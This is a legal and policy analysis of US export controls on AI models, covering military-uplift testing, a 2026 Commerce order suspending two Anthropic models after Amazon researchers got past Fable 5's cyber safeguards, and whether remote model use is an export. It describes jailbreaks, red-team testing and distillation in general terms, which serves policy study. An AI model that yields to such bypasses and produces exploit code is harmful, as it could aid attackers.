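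ECRA's general policy, which BIS cited in its January 2025 rule, is to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution" to another country's military potential. The U.S. Code adds that the contribution must be detrimental to American national security and that the government must first consider the effect on the economy. A model that halved the time French engineers need to design a drone would contribute as much to military potential as one that did the same for Chinese engineers, but it would be hard to call the result detrimental. A finding therefore has to be about a particular foreign force, or at least a type of force, before it helps much in judging whether the statutory standard is met. Conventional weapons are clearly within the law's scope, since the same policy statement names their proliferation as a reason for controls, along with preserving the "qualitative military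 superiority of the United States".

Developers' safety testing offers less guidance on conventional weapons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes major American laboratories testing whether their models could help someone design or deploy weapons of mass destruction. Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. Anthropic's 2026 study of targeting and conventional weapons measured abilities closer to those in the drone example. But for any such measurement to serve as a threshold, someone must decide in advance which result will lead to a restriction.

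For drone guidance, a usable threshold might be that the model cuts design time by a third for engineers as skilled as those of a named country, compared with the best tools they can already get. The hypothetical CAISI finding would fail on either comparison, since the model saved experienced engineers about a ninth of their time and saved novices a sixth compared with the foreign model. A model with a headline result of 50% could therefore barely change what a major military can do.

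### Controlled data as a substitute for uplift

The Law Reform Institute's test, described earlier, produced a different kind of finding. Every model answered plain questions with information that would probably count as controlled technical data. Just Security presents this as a proof of concept, and the test does not show how often the models produce such data or which model is worst. The institute kept the weapon categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the rules. That was responsible, but it means outsiders cannot repeat the test or tell whether the information concerned a simple part or a missile seeker.

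The test probably understates the problem in one respect, because it used plain questions and a foreign weapons engineer would have no reason to stick to those. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defences more than 70% of the time.

A model can produce controlled data without giving any uplift. ITAR defines technical data by what it is for, such as designing or operating a weapon, whether or not the reader already has it. An accurate design for a part of a forty-year-old missile might be controlled but useless to an army with better missiles.

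A model can also give uplift without producing controlled data. In CAISI's experiment, the model might have saved the 50 days by fixing errors in simulation code, explaining control theory from textbooks and suggesting what to try next. An ITAR expert could read every transcript and find nothing that the State Department controls.

A finding like the institute's nonetheless has a more direct legal effect. If a model's answer is technical data, sending it to a foreign person may already require permission, whether or not anyone has measured uplift or written a letter. Who would count as the exporter is a separate question. The institute's method could therefore give the government grounds to act over information of little military value, and miss general engineering help that a foreign army would value more. It is also slow to apply at scale, because an expert may need hours to classify one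 piece of information.

### CAISI and BIS

None of the legal tests mentions CAISI or requires anyone to test a model. Under the rules on military use, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration gives the notice to a company or directs someone else to do so. The notice can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. The finding with legal force is therefore a BIS official's judgement about risk, which may rely on a CAISI experiment, an intelligence briefing or published reports.

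BIS relies on CAISI for at least some of the technical work, as Kessler indicated in the July testimony reported by S&P Global. This division of labour makes sense, but a military finding needs information that CAISI can't easily supply. Its testers can measure what engineers do with a model. They are less likely to know how good a foreign design bureau is, which models it already uses, or whether it has tried to get the one being tested. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are the obvious sources for this, but BIS does not need their approval to issue a letter.

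BIS has to involve other agencies in some related decisions. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which foreign companies go on the government's list of military end users. When a company applies for a licence under section 4817, Commerce must take account of what the Director of National Intelligence reports about the threat. The only good reason to require less interagency agreement for a letter restricting a model with millions of users than for listing one foreign buyer is that the letter may be urgent. BIS could meet that concern by sending the letter first and completing the joint review within a few weeks.

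CAISI and BIS also report to the same Secretary of Commerce. A Secretary who wants a restriction can ask CAISI for a test or impose the restriction without one. In their June letter, the four House members asked which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had prepared the technical evaluations, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. The second answer would be especially useful because uplift depends on what other models can do.

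### When export rules get in the way of testing

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can break export law. Bloomfield and his co-authors make this argument about biosecurity, where many of the best experts are foreign. Under the deemed export rule, an American tester who shows a British colleague in San Francisco how a model would weaponise anthrax may have exported controlled information to Britain. The same applies to sharing the prompts, the test report, or work on fixing the model afterwards.

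Permission can take a month or more, but competitive pressure leads laboratories to finish their tests within weeks. A laboratory can then delay its release, use only American testers and accept a worse test, or risk a violation. OpenAI complained about these rules to the White House in October 2025 and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

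Bloomfield and colleagues think the rules, though an obstacle, also give developers a reason to test carefully before release, because a developer might be liable if its released model could give controlled biological information to foreigners. They want the agencies to publish guidance and create narrow exceptions for approved testers, with staff screening, record-keeping and audits.

CAISI's drone experiment would raise some of the same difficulties. Suppose the 40 engineers include a Briton and an Indian, and the model gives them a working guidance design for an attack drone. That design is probably technical data under ITAR, which has fewer exceptions than the EAR. ITAR does have some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but they exclude biological agents. CAISI might therefore find it easier to include a British engineer in a drone test than a British biologist in a test involving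 weaponised pathogens. The exemptions would not help with the Indian engineer.

The need for foreign staff is probably smaller too. American defence companies employ many engineers who already work under ITAR, so CAISI could recruit only Americans for a drone test. AI companies would have more trouble, because their foreign engineers may be unable to see the transcripts that show what needs fixing.

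Export law may also limit what developers can share with foreign institutes. An American developer that sends Britain's AI Security Institute a report containing the guidance design has probably exported technical data. It could probably avoid this by sending only the result, that the model halved the design time, but the British testers would then have to trust the number without checking the designs behind it. They could instead run the experiment themselves through the developer's website, but how the law treats that depends on whether remote use counts as an export.

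Another rule is a greater concern for biosecurity researchers than for drone testers. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars Americans from providing, without a licence, services they know "may assist or benefit" certain weapons programmes. For chemical and biological weapons, the ban covers programmes in any country, so a researcher who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might fear that this counts as assistance. Bloomfield and his co-authors think it should not, but want BIS to say so. For missiles, the ban covers only programmes in or by listed countries, so an experiment in an American laboratory that involves no such country seems to be well outside it.

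BIS and the State Department could remove much of the delay without new legislation, because both can already issue permissions that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. If CAISI's regular foreign testers had such permissions before a new model arrived, they could start work as soon as they had access to it.

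## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department has used export law only once to stop a model that the public was already using. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that evening Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, so the case is only partial evidence about conventional military uplift, but it is the best evidence available of how the government gets from a worrying test result to an order.

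### The executive order and the release of Fable 5

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government up to 30 days' access before sending the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

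The order states that nothing in its section on these models authorises mandatory licensing. A later clause, however, preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which include BIS's power to require export licences. The letter to Anthropic therefore didn't break the order, though a developer who had relied on the disclaimer could fairly have felt misled.

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, well before the agencies' deadline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests so that they would be less likely to let a dangerous one through. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing,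 its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours before the launch helping it attack Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company said that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. If that is right, Anthropic had already done much of what a developer would do under the voluntary framework, and the government still imposed an export control on it. This weakens Kessler's argument that the threat of a control gives developers a reason to take the voluntary route.

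### From the Amazon report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials about the findings, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

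One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

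Lutnick's order restricted all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every American customer too, although the order did not formally apply to them. Reddie remarks in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the control "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He added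 that it wanted to lift the control once Anthropic had patched the flaw. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, via Politico, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

Anthropic considered the bypass minor and said it had received only verbal evidence of it. Someone had essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company objected, officials still insisted the bypass had unlocked dangerous capabilities.

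These accounts can be reconciled. Officials may well have pleaded for hours without handing over the technical evidence, and Amodei may have refused because nothing he had seen looked serious. But a 90-minute deadline made little sense if officials wanted a fix, because Anthropic later needed up to two and a half weeks to train and deploy one. Within 90 minutes, it could realistically only have withdrawn the model.

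Some people suspected another motive for the June letter, retaliation for a dispute between Anthropic and the administration earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a California judge called that designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but in September a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). None of this proves that the June letter was retaliation. The government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, which suggests a wider concern about frontier models, although that was a request rather than an order.

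### The two legal grounds

The letter cited two grounds, section 4817 of ECRA and the military-intelligence rule. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used section 4817 before. The letter warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

According to the Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. A company that receives such a letter knows which regulation it must obey, but it can't tell what evidence the government has, which could be an intercepted message from a Chinese intelligence unit or only a report from Amazon.

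The bypass also fits the military-intelligence ground badly, because any user, not only a spy, could have exploited this weakness in Fable's safeguards. It doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5 either, since the partners who had that version already had a model with fewer safeguards.

A second reported concern would explain both. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the controls to a fear that an organisation with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, could expose the model to China. If officials had good evidence of this, they faced a classic export control problem, in which a customer might pass on a sensitive item. Lutnick could have dealt with that by requiring a licence for that customer alone.

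The order's requirement applied worldwide, although the military-intelligence rule covers users from only a short list of countries. Mayer Brown says that nobody had previously used this ground for a requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

One way the government could defend the wider scope is to point out that the rule covers a risk of "diversion", so an export to Brazil may count if the Brazilian customer is likely to pass the item to the GRU. This argument would work for weights, which a recipient can copy and resend. It is weaker for a Canadian accountant's ordinary account, and weaker still for one of Anthropic's French engineers in San Francisco. BIS would need some reason to think that each of these groups posed an unacceptable risk.

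The other defence is that section 4817 has no list of countries, so it can support a worldwide requirement. But it may not let Commerce act before the formal identification process ends. Lutnick combined the speed of the military-intelligence rule with the reach of section 4817, and it is doubtful that either provision alone would have allowed both.

Mayer Brown also points out that ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter does not identify what the two models were necessary for. If testers showed that a model helped engineers design a weapon, such as an attack drone, BIS could name that weapon. It would still have to argue that the model was "necessary", which is hard if engineers can design the same drone without it in twice the time.

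The letter also treated the use of a hosted model as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as an unprecedented use of these laws.

### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that the talks had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list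 at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

The government released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Mythos 5 was going to a known list of organisations, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5. Export officials are used to judging customers, and a list of approved customers is much like the conditions they attach to an ordinary licence.

The list was also strange because an export control doesn't stop an American company from supplying American users, so Anthropic should not have needed permission to give Mythos 5 to US citizens at a US bank. Formally, the exemption mattered only for the bank's foreign employees. But Anthropic could not separate the two groups, so in practice the government's list determined which American organisations could use an American model.

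Lutnick also narrowed the requirement by letter instead of granting licences. The negotiations had none of the deadlines or appeal rights that come with licence applications, and the companies and foreign governments waiting for access could not know when the talks would end. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated by how much they depended on decisions in Washington, and Axios reports that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

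On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions, taken from a letter Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

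Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In this sense the order achieved what Sacks said the government wanted, although Anthropic maintains that the behaviour it now blocks was routine defensive work.

The commitment on future models goes well beyond that fix. Nobody had found anything wrong with those models, most of which did not yet exist. Anthropic has described its side of the agreement in more detail. It promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, have its own staff work beside them, warn promptly of serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It was already doing some of this. All of it would be valuable to an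 official trying to learn about military uplift, probably more so than the 18-day restriction. But the government obtained these commitments while it was keeping the company's best product off the market, and most people would hardly call that voluntary.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and was limiting the launch at the government's request. It had also told the government who the partners were. OpenAI objected to such limits becoming the usual practice because they kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders, but it agreed to this one as the "strongest path to broader availability", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases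 GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the broad release followed on 9 July.

The government therefore got a 13-day delay without writing a letter. The request had some advantages over an order, since OpenAI could plan its launch around it, nobody lost a tool they were already using, and the company didn't have to check anyone's nationality. However, a request leaves nothing for a court to review, and no legal standard governs when officials may make one. This one also kept the model from most Americans, which an export control can't formally do. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government issue an order against Anthropic.

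### Whether there was a finding

Outsiders can see which legal instrument the government chose in June, but very little of the testing and analysis that should have come first.

Amazon's researchers showed that Fable would do something it was supposed to refuse, but they did not test for uplift, meaning whether it helped anyone do something new. After the letter, Anthropic compared Fable with other models. It reports that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the demonstration of the exploit. On those tasks, then, the bypass added practically nothing to what an attacker could get elsewhere.

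Anthropic had an interest in this result, which applies only to the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials feared that the same technique would unlock Mythos's much greater abilities, and tests on easy vulnerabilities cannot rule that out. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no such abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. It adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already held that view of the old safeguards on 12 June, its work was probably not the basis for the letter. But this is Anthropic's account, and CAISI may have reached its view only during the negotiations.

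Kessler did not clear this up when he testified in July. When a congresswoman asked him about a report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, he would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He pointed to CAISI for the analysis itself and confirmed that the letter had gone out without an interagency review.

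If CAISI assessed the bypass before the letter, it probably worked fast, because Fable had been public for only three days. It may have had results from before the launch, but a source close to Anthropic says the government approved the model at that stage. Officials then changed their minds, either because of the Amazon report or for another reason, such as the concern about China. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have been natural reviewers of the claim about foreign military intelligence.

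Four House members, two from each party, had already asked about most of these gaps. In their letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu put twelve questions to Lutnick. Besides asking who had evaluated the models and how other models compared, they wanted to know:

- the factual basis for the finding of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use;
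- when the government first told Anthropic of its concern, and whether it gave the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem;
- the criteria for lifting the requirement or granting a licence, and the name of whoever would decide.

The members wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied. In his testimony, Kessler answered part of the question about evaluators by pointing to CAISI, and the letters of 26 and 30 June showed that Lutnick made the decision, at least formally. The conditions he set on 30 June are the closest thing to public criteria for lifting such an order. They consist of promises by the company, so another developer cannot learn from them how its model would have to perform in a test.

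Officials could have answered the question about comparable models within days by running Amazon's prompts, or plain requests for the same work, on a few other models, as Anthropic did. The government would have had a much stronger case if the other models had failed, but restricting Fable alone would have protected very little if they had succeeded.

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is nearly the definition of uplift. For a foreign army, it should count for more than effort or ease of discovery, because an intelligence service has the staff to find an obscure technique and the patience to make it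 work.

### From hacking to conventional weapons

Some of what happened in June would have been different if testers had found that a model helped with drones or targeting, most clearly the speed of the response. An attacker can use a working exploit on the day the model writes it, which gives officials a reason to act first and review the evidence later. A better drone design still has to go through prototypes, flight tests and a factory, so the government would usually have time for a few weeks of joint review. That makes the June letter a poor precedent for skipping such a review. Help with finding targets in a war already under way would be more like the cyber case.

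A finding about conventional weapons would also be harder to resolve with a patch. Anthropic could block a single technique because it knew what the prompts looked like. But a model may be good at designing guidance systems because it is good at engineering in general, and a company that makes delivery drones may send it the same requests as an army. A classifier strict enough to block the army's requests would also block many from civilian industry. The government might then have to keep the restriction in place for months or limit the model to vetted customers, and either would cost the developer far more than an 18-day interruption.

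The June executive order does little to produce findings of military uplift. It designates a model a "covered frontier model" based on classified benchmarks that measure only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at planning air strikes might therefore never qualify for the framework's early government access. BIS could still send the developer a letter, with the rule on military end uses as an additional legal ground, which Lutnick did not rely on in June. But an agency would first have to think of testing the model's military capabilities.

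### The Legion lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the letter came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the directive and, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), to suspend it while the case went on. Legion argued that the government had exceeded the limits set by ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the emergency sanctions law), and the Administrative Procedure Act (the usual statute for challenging agencies).

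The last claim had an obvious problem, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of that statute. Legion's better argument was probably that ECRA did not authorise the letter, either because the models were not "technology" or because a customer's use of them was not an export. To rule on that argument, a judge would have had to address the weakest parts of the government's position.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on the order. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". BIS can therefore still claim every power that Lutnick used in June. A future challenger would face the same timing problem, since the government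 can lift an order before a court rules on it. The developer is better placed to sue than a customer, but it also has the most to gain from a quick settlement.

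## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

Legion dropped its lawsuit before a judge decided whether a customer abroad using a hosted model counts as an export. The answer affects how much export law can do about closed-weight models, because if the law controlled only the weights, a foreign army could still pay for the same capability through an account.

If remote use of a model is not an export or other transfer, BIS usually cannot require a license for it, even after a strong finding of military uplift. The rules on military users, missiles and weapons of mass destruction mostly apply to exports and other transfers of an item.

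Suppose an engineer at a drone maker in Shenzhen opens an ordinary account with an American developer and asks its closed-weight model for software that steers an attack drone to a moving target without satellite navigation. The model runs on a server in Virginia and sends back 300 lines of code with an explanation. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules are written for one party transferring an identifiable item to another, so they are awkward to apply to a model that anyone can use at any time. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, access to the running model, and the model's answers.

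### The weights

Weights fit the regulations best because they are a file that someone either sends abroad or does not. Harvard Law Review accepts that a developer probably releases technology to a foreign employee by letting them work directly with the weights.

The deemed export rule may not cover model weights. It covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. BIS classed weights as technology in a 2025 entry that it has since removed. If a court decided that weights were more like object code, a developer could show them to a foreign employee in California without making a deemed export, although sending them to Shenzhen would still be an export.

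In the example, the weights stay in Virginia, so a control on exporting them doesn't affect the engineer's request. If the model ran in Singapore, the developer would have had to export the weights there. If that export required a licence, BIS could have made it a condition that no Chinese military supplier use the model. BIS took a similar approach in its November 2026 rule on chips, which, according to Morrison Foerster, doesn't treat each customer's remote use as an export. A developer could avoid such a licence condition by serving its foreign customers from the United States.

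### Access to the running model

BIS had said for years that using someone else's computer over the internet is not an export. It first said so in an advisory opinion (a written answer to one company's questions) about firms that rent out computing power. BIS (2009) concluded that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

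In a second opinion, in 2011, BIS said that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for its foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

The third opinion came closest to the remote use of an AI model, because the customers were using the provider's software. A company asked about online stores where people run a program on the server instead of downloading it. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS answered that the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back, so nobody exports software. The company also asked about encryption programs with special restrictions on foreign governments, and BIS said it had no basis for requiring a licence if those governments used the programs on an American server.

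Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view literalist, because someone who runs Photoshop on a distant server gets the same use from it as from an installed copy, apart from a slight lag. This is a fair criticism of the policy, since an engineer in Shenzhen who wants a guidance system has no reason to care where the weights are. But under a law that licenses transfers, whether remote use counts as an export depends on what someone transferred.

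BIS then revised the regulations themselves. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it explained that a "release" happens only when a foreign person's inspection of an item, or an exchange with that person, reveals technology or source code, so theoretical or potential access is not enough. BIS added that, with two exceptions, it does not control services as such.

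The June letter to Anthropic departed from this by treating use through an API as a release. Mayer Brown notes that the three opinions were still on BIS's website and that companies had widely relied on them.

The government has some arguments that remote use counts as an export. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) cautioned that the first two opinions covered only a limited range of scenarios. The provider in 2009 could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI developer builds the model and can read the prompts. BIS also wrote in 2014 that "there may be export of technology" even when no software is exported. If the model is itself technology, using it may transfer some of that technology.

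Using a model remotely is difficult to treat as an export of its weights, because the user would have to learn the weights. An engineer in Shenzhen who asks a model how to guide a drone learns how to do so but nothing about the weights that produced the answer. She has received an output, which raises separate legal questions.

The Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to reply that users can extract the model indirectly through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to Hoefer, the reported concern about Chinese access to Mythos was partly about distillation, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

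A Harvard Law Review piece counters this argument by comparing distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. On this reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not amount to a release either.

This comparison helps Anthropic's foreign staff in San Francisco more than its customers abroad, because emailing a compiled program to Shenzhen is an export. Distillation also appears to have happened already, since Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories collected 16 million exchanges. But distillation produces a new model with different weights, so its makers reproduce some of the original's abilities without receiving the original. At most, the argument supports limits on accounts that send questions in bulk, which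 would not cover the Shenzhen engineer's single question.

Harvard Law Review also says that Anthropic could plausibly use the exclusion for published software, since so many people can use the model. That defence looks weak. It also undermines the better defence that users never receive the model, because it requires Anthropic to argue that the public has obtained it.

As the rules are now written, the engineer's use of the model is probably not an export in itself. A judge could still disagree if they gave more weight to national security or thought that a model differed enough from rented computing power.

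### Services that BIS can already restrict

Under one of the two exceptions for services, Americans need a licence to knowingly help certain foreign weapons programmes. This rule also worries biosecurity researchers. BIS pointed out in its 2009 opinion that it applies to cloud providers even when they export nothing. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will help such a programme. Since 2021 the rule has also covered support for military-intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries.

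If the developer learned that the Shenzhen drone had enough range and payload to count as a missile, it would probably need a licence to keep helping. BIS could enforce that requirement without deciding whether remote access is an export. But the requirement depends on what the developer knows about a customer, which nobody can learn by testing the model. It also doesn't cover much of conventional uplift, such as helping an ordinary army unit with planning or logistics.

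The Treasury Department's sanctions cover services more directly than export controls do. Its Russia sanctions extend to some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. However, the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### The model's answers

The 300 lines of code are easier to call an export than the use of the model, because information leaves Virginia and someone in Shenzhen reads it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers are themselves technology, since the EAR's definition covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release. If the code is specific to guiding a weapon, it is probably controlled technology or, under ITAR, technical data. If the model had refused, or had only explained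 textbook control theory, nothing controlled would have left the country.

This theory supports restricting particular answers better than it supports the June letter, which, as Harvard Law Review notes, restricted the models themselves. People have, at most, potential access to answers that no user has yet asked for. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that the developer's safeguards are not good enough.

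An export also requires an exporter. In 2009 BIS said that a cloud provider is generally not the exporter of data that customers generate on its computers. The foreign customer receives the main benefit but cannot be the exporter either, because the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. On that reasoning, nobody would need a licence to send the drone code to Shenzhen.

Just Security argues that the developer is the exporter because it decides whom to serve and which safeguards to build. This seems right for a closed-weight model that its developer hosts. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs and data on a provider's computers, whereas here the developer's model generates the sensitive material.

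Developers could face severe penalties. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove fault, and in Just Security's view a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the developer. If BIS treated every controlled answer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 1,000 answers would in theory be about $374 million at January 2025 rates, more than all the penalties BIS imposed in 2025 combined. In practice BIS would probably settle for far less.

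A developer could defend itself by citing BIS's 2016 statement that a hacker who steals controlled technology from a database has caused its release, and the company that stored it there has not. A jailbreaker is somewhat like that hacker, but uses a service that the developer offers to the public, and the information may not exist until the developer's model generates it.

To comply, a developer would have to classify each answer in the seconds before the user saw it. It would need to know whether the content was controlled, whether the same information was already published, and who was asking. In Just Security's example, sending a piece of information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, giving the same information to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden.

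Refusing every question near a controlled subject would be simpler but also block a lot of civilian engineering work. Just Security recommends that the agencies accept that filters will miss some things, and that they be strictest about the most sensitive technologies.

A finding of military uplift could help BIS choose which subjects to restrict. If testers found that a model was unusually good at drone guidance, BIS could ask the developer to block that subject for unverified users and leave most other engineering unrestricted. The filter would still miss general engineering help, such as debugging a simulation.

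### Checking who is foreign

Any rule about foreign users requires the developer to identify them, which Anthropic could not do in June. The June letter restricted exports by both territory and nationality. If access counts as an export, the territorial restriction covers an American working in Paris and the nationality restriction covers a German student in Boston, so checking users' locations would not have been enough.

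For deemed exports, BIS uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Before the 2016 rule, companies told BIS that permanent residency in a foreign country is hard to establish. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but postponed addressing the problem. When someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, which is feasible for one new employee but not for millions of customers.

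A worldwide requirement is simpler to administer than one for a few countries, because the developer only has to separate Americans and permanent residents from everyone else. But it shuts out every customer in Britain and Japan to stop a small number of people elsewhere. A rule covering only China and Russia would spare allies, but the developer would need to know each user's nationality. Under either rule, the developer could ask for passports, as banks do, which would deter casual users, though an intelligence service could use a front company or a borrowed identity.

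An AI laboratory already knows which of its employees are foreign, but those employees need the models for their work. According to Just Security, staff may use models before the developer has added all the safeguards, and internal models may be more capable than public ones. A foreign engineer could therefore get controlled information that no customer could get. A laboratory can manage that risk with logs and access limits on a few subjects. A rule that treated all access as an export would be much stricter, because the engineer would need a licence before using the model at all.

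### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in Congress, would give BIS the power that the June letter assumed it had. It would add remote access to the activities ECRA covers, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Remote access would mean a foreign person using a network connection to reach an item subject to the law from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to American national security or foreign policy.

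A finding of military uplift, such as evidence that a model halves the time needed to design a guidance system, would support a determination of serious risk. The Secretary would not need such evidence, however, and the "could pose" standard is easy to meet.

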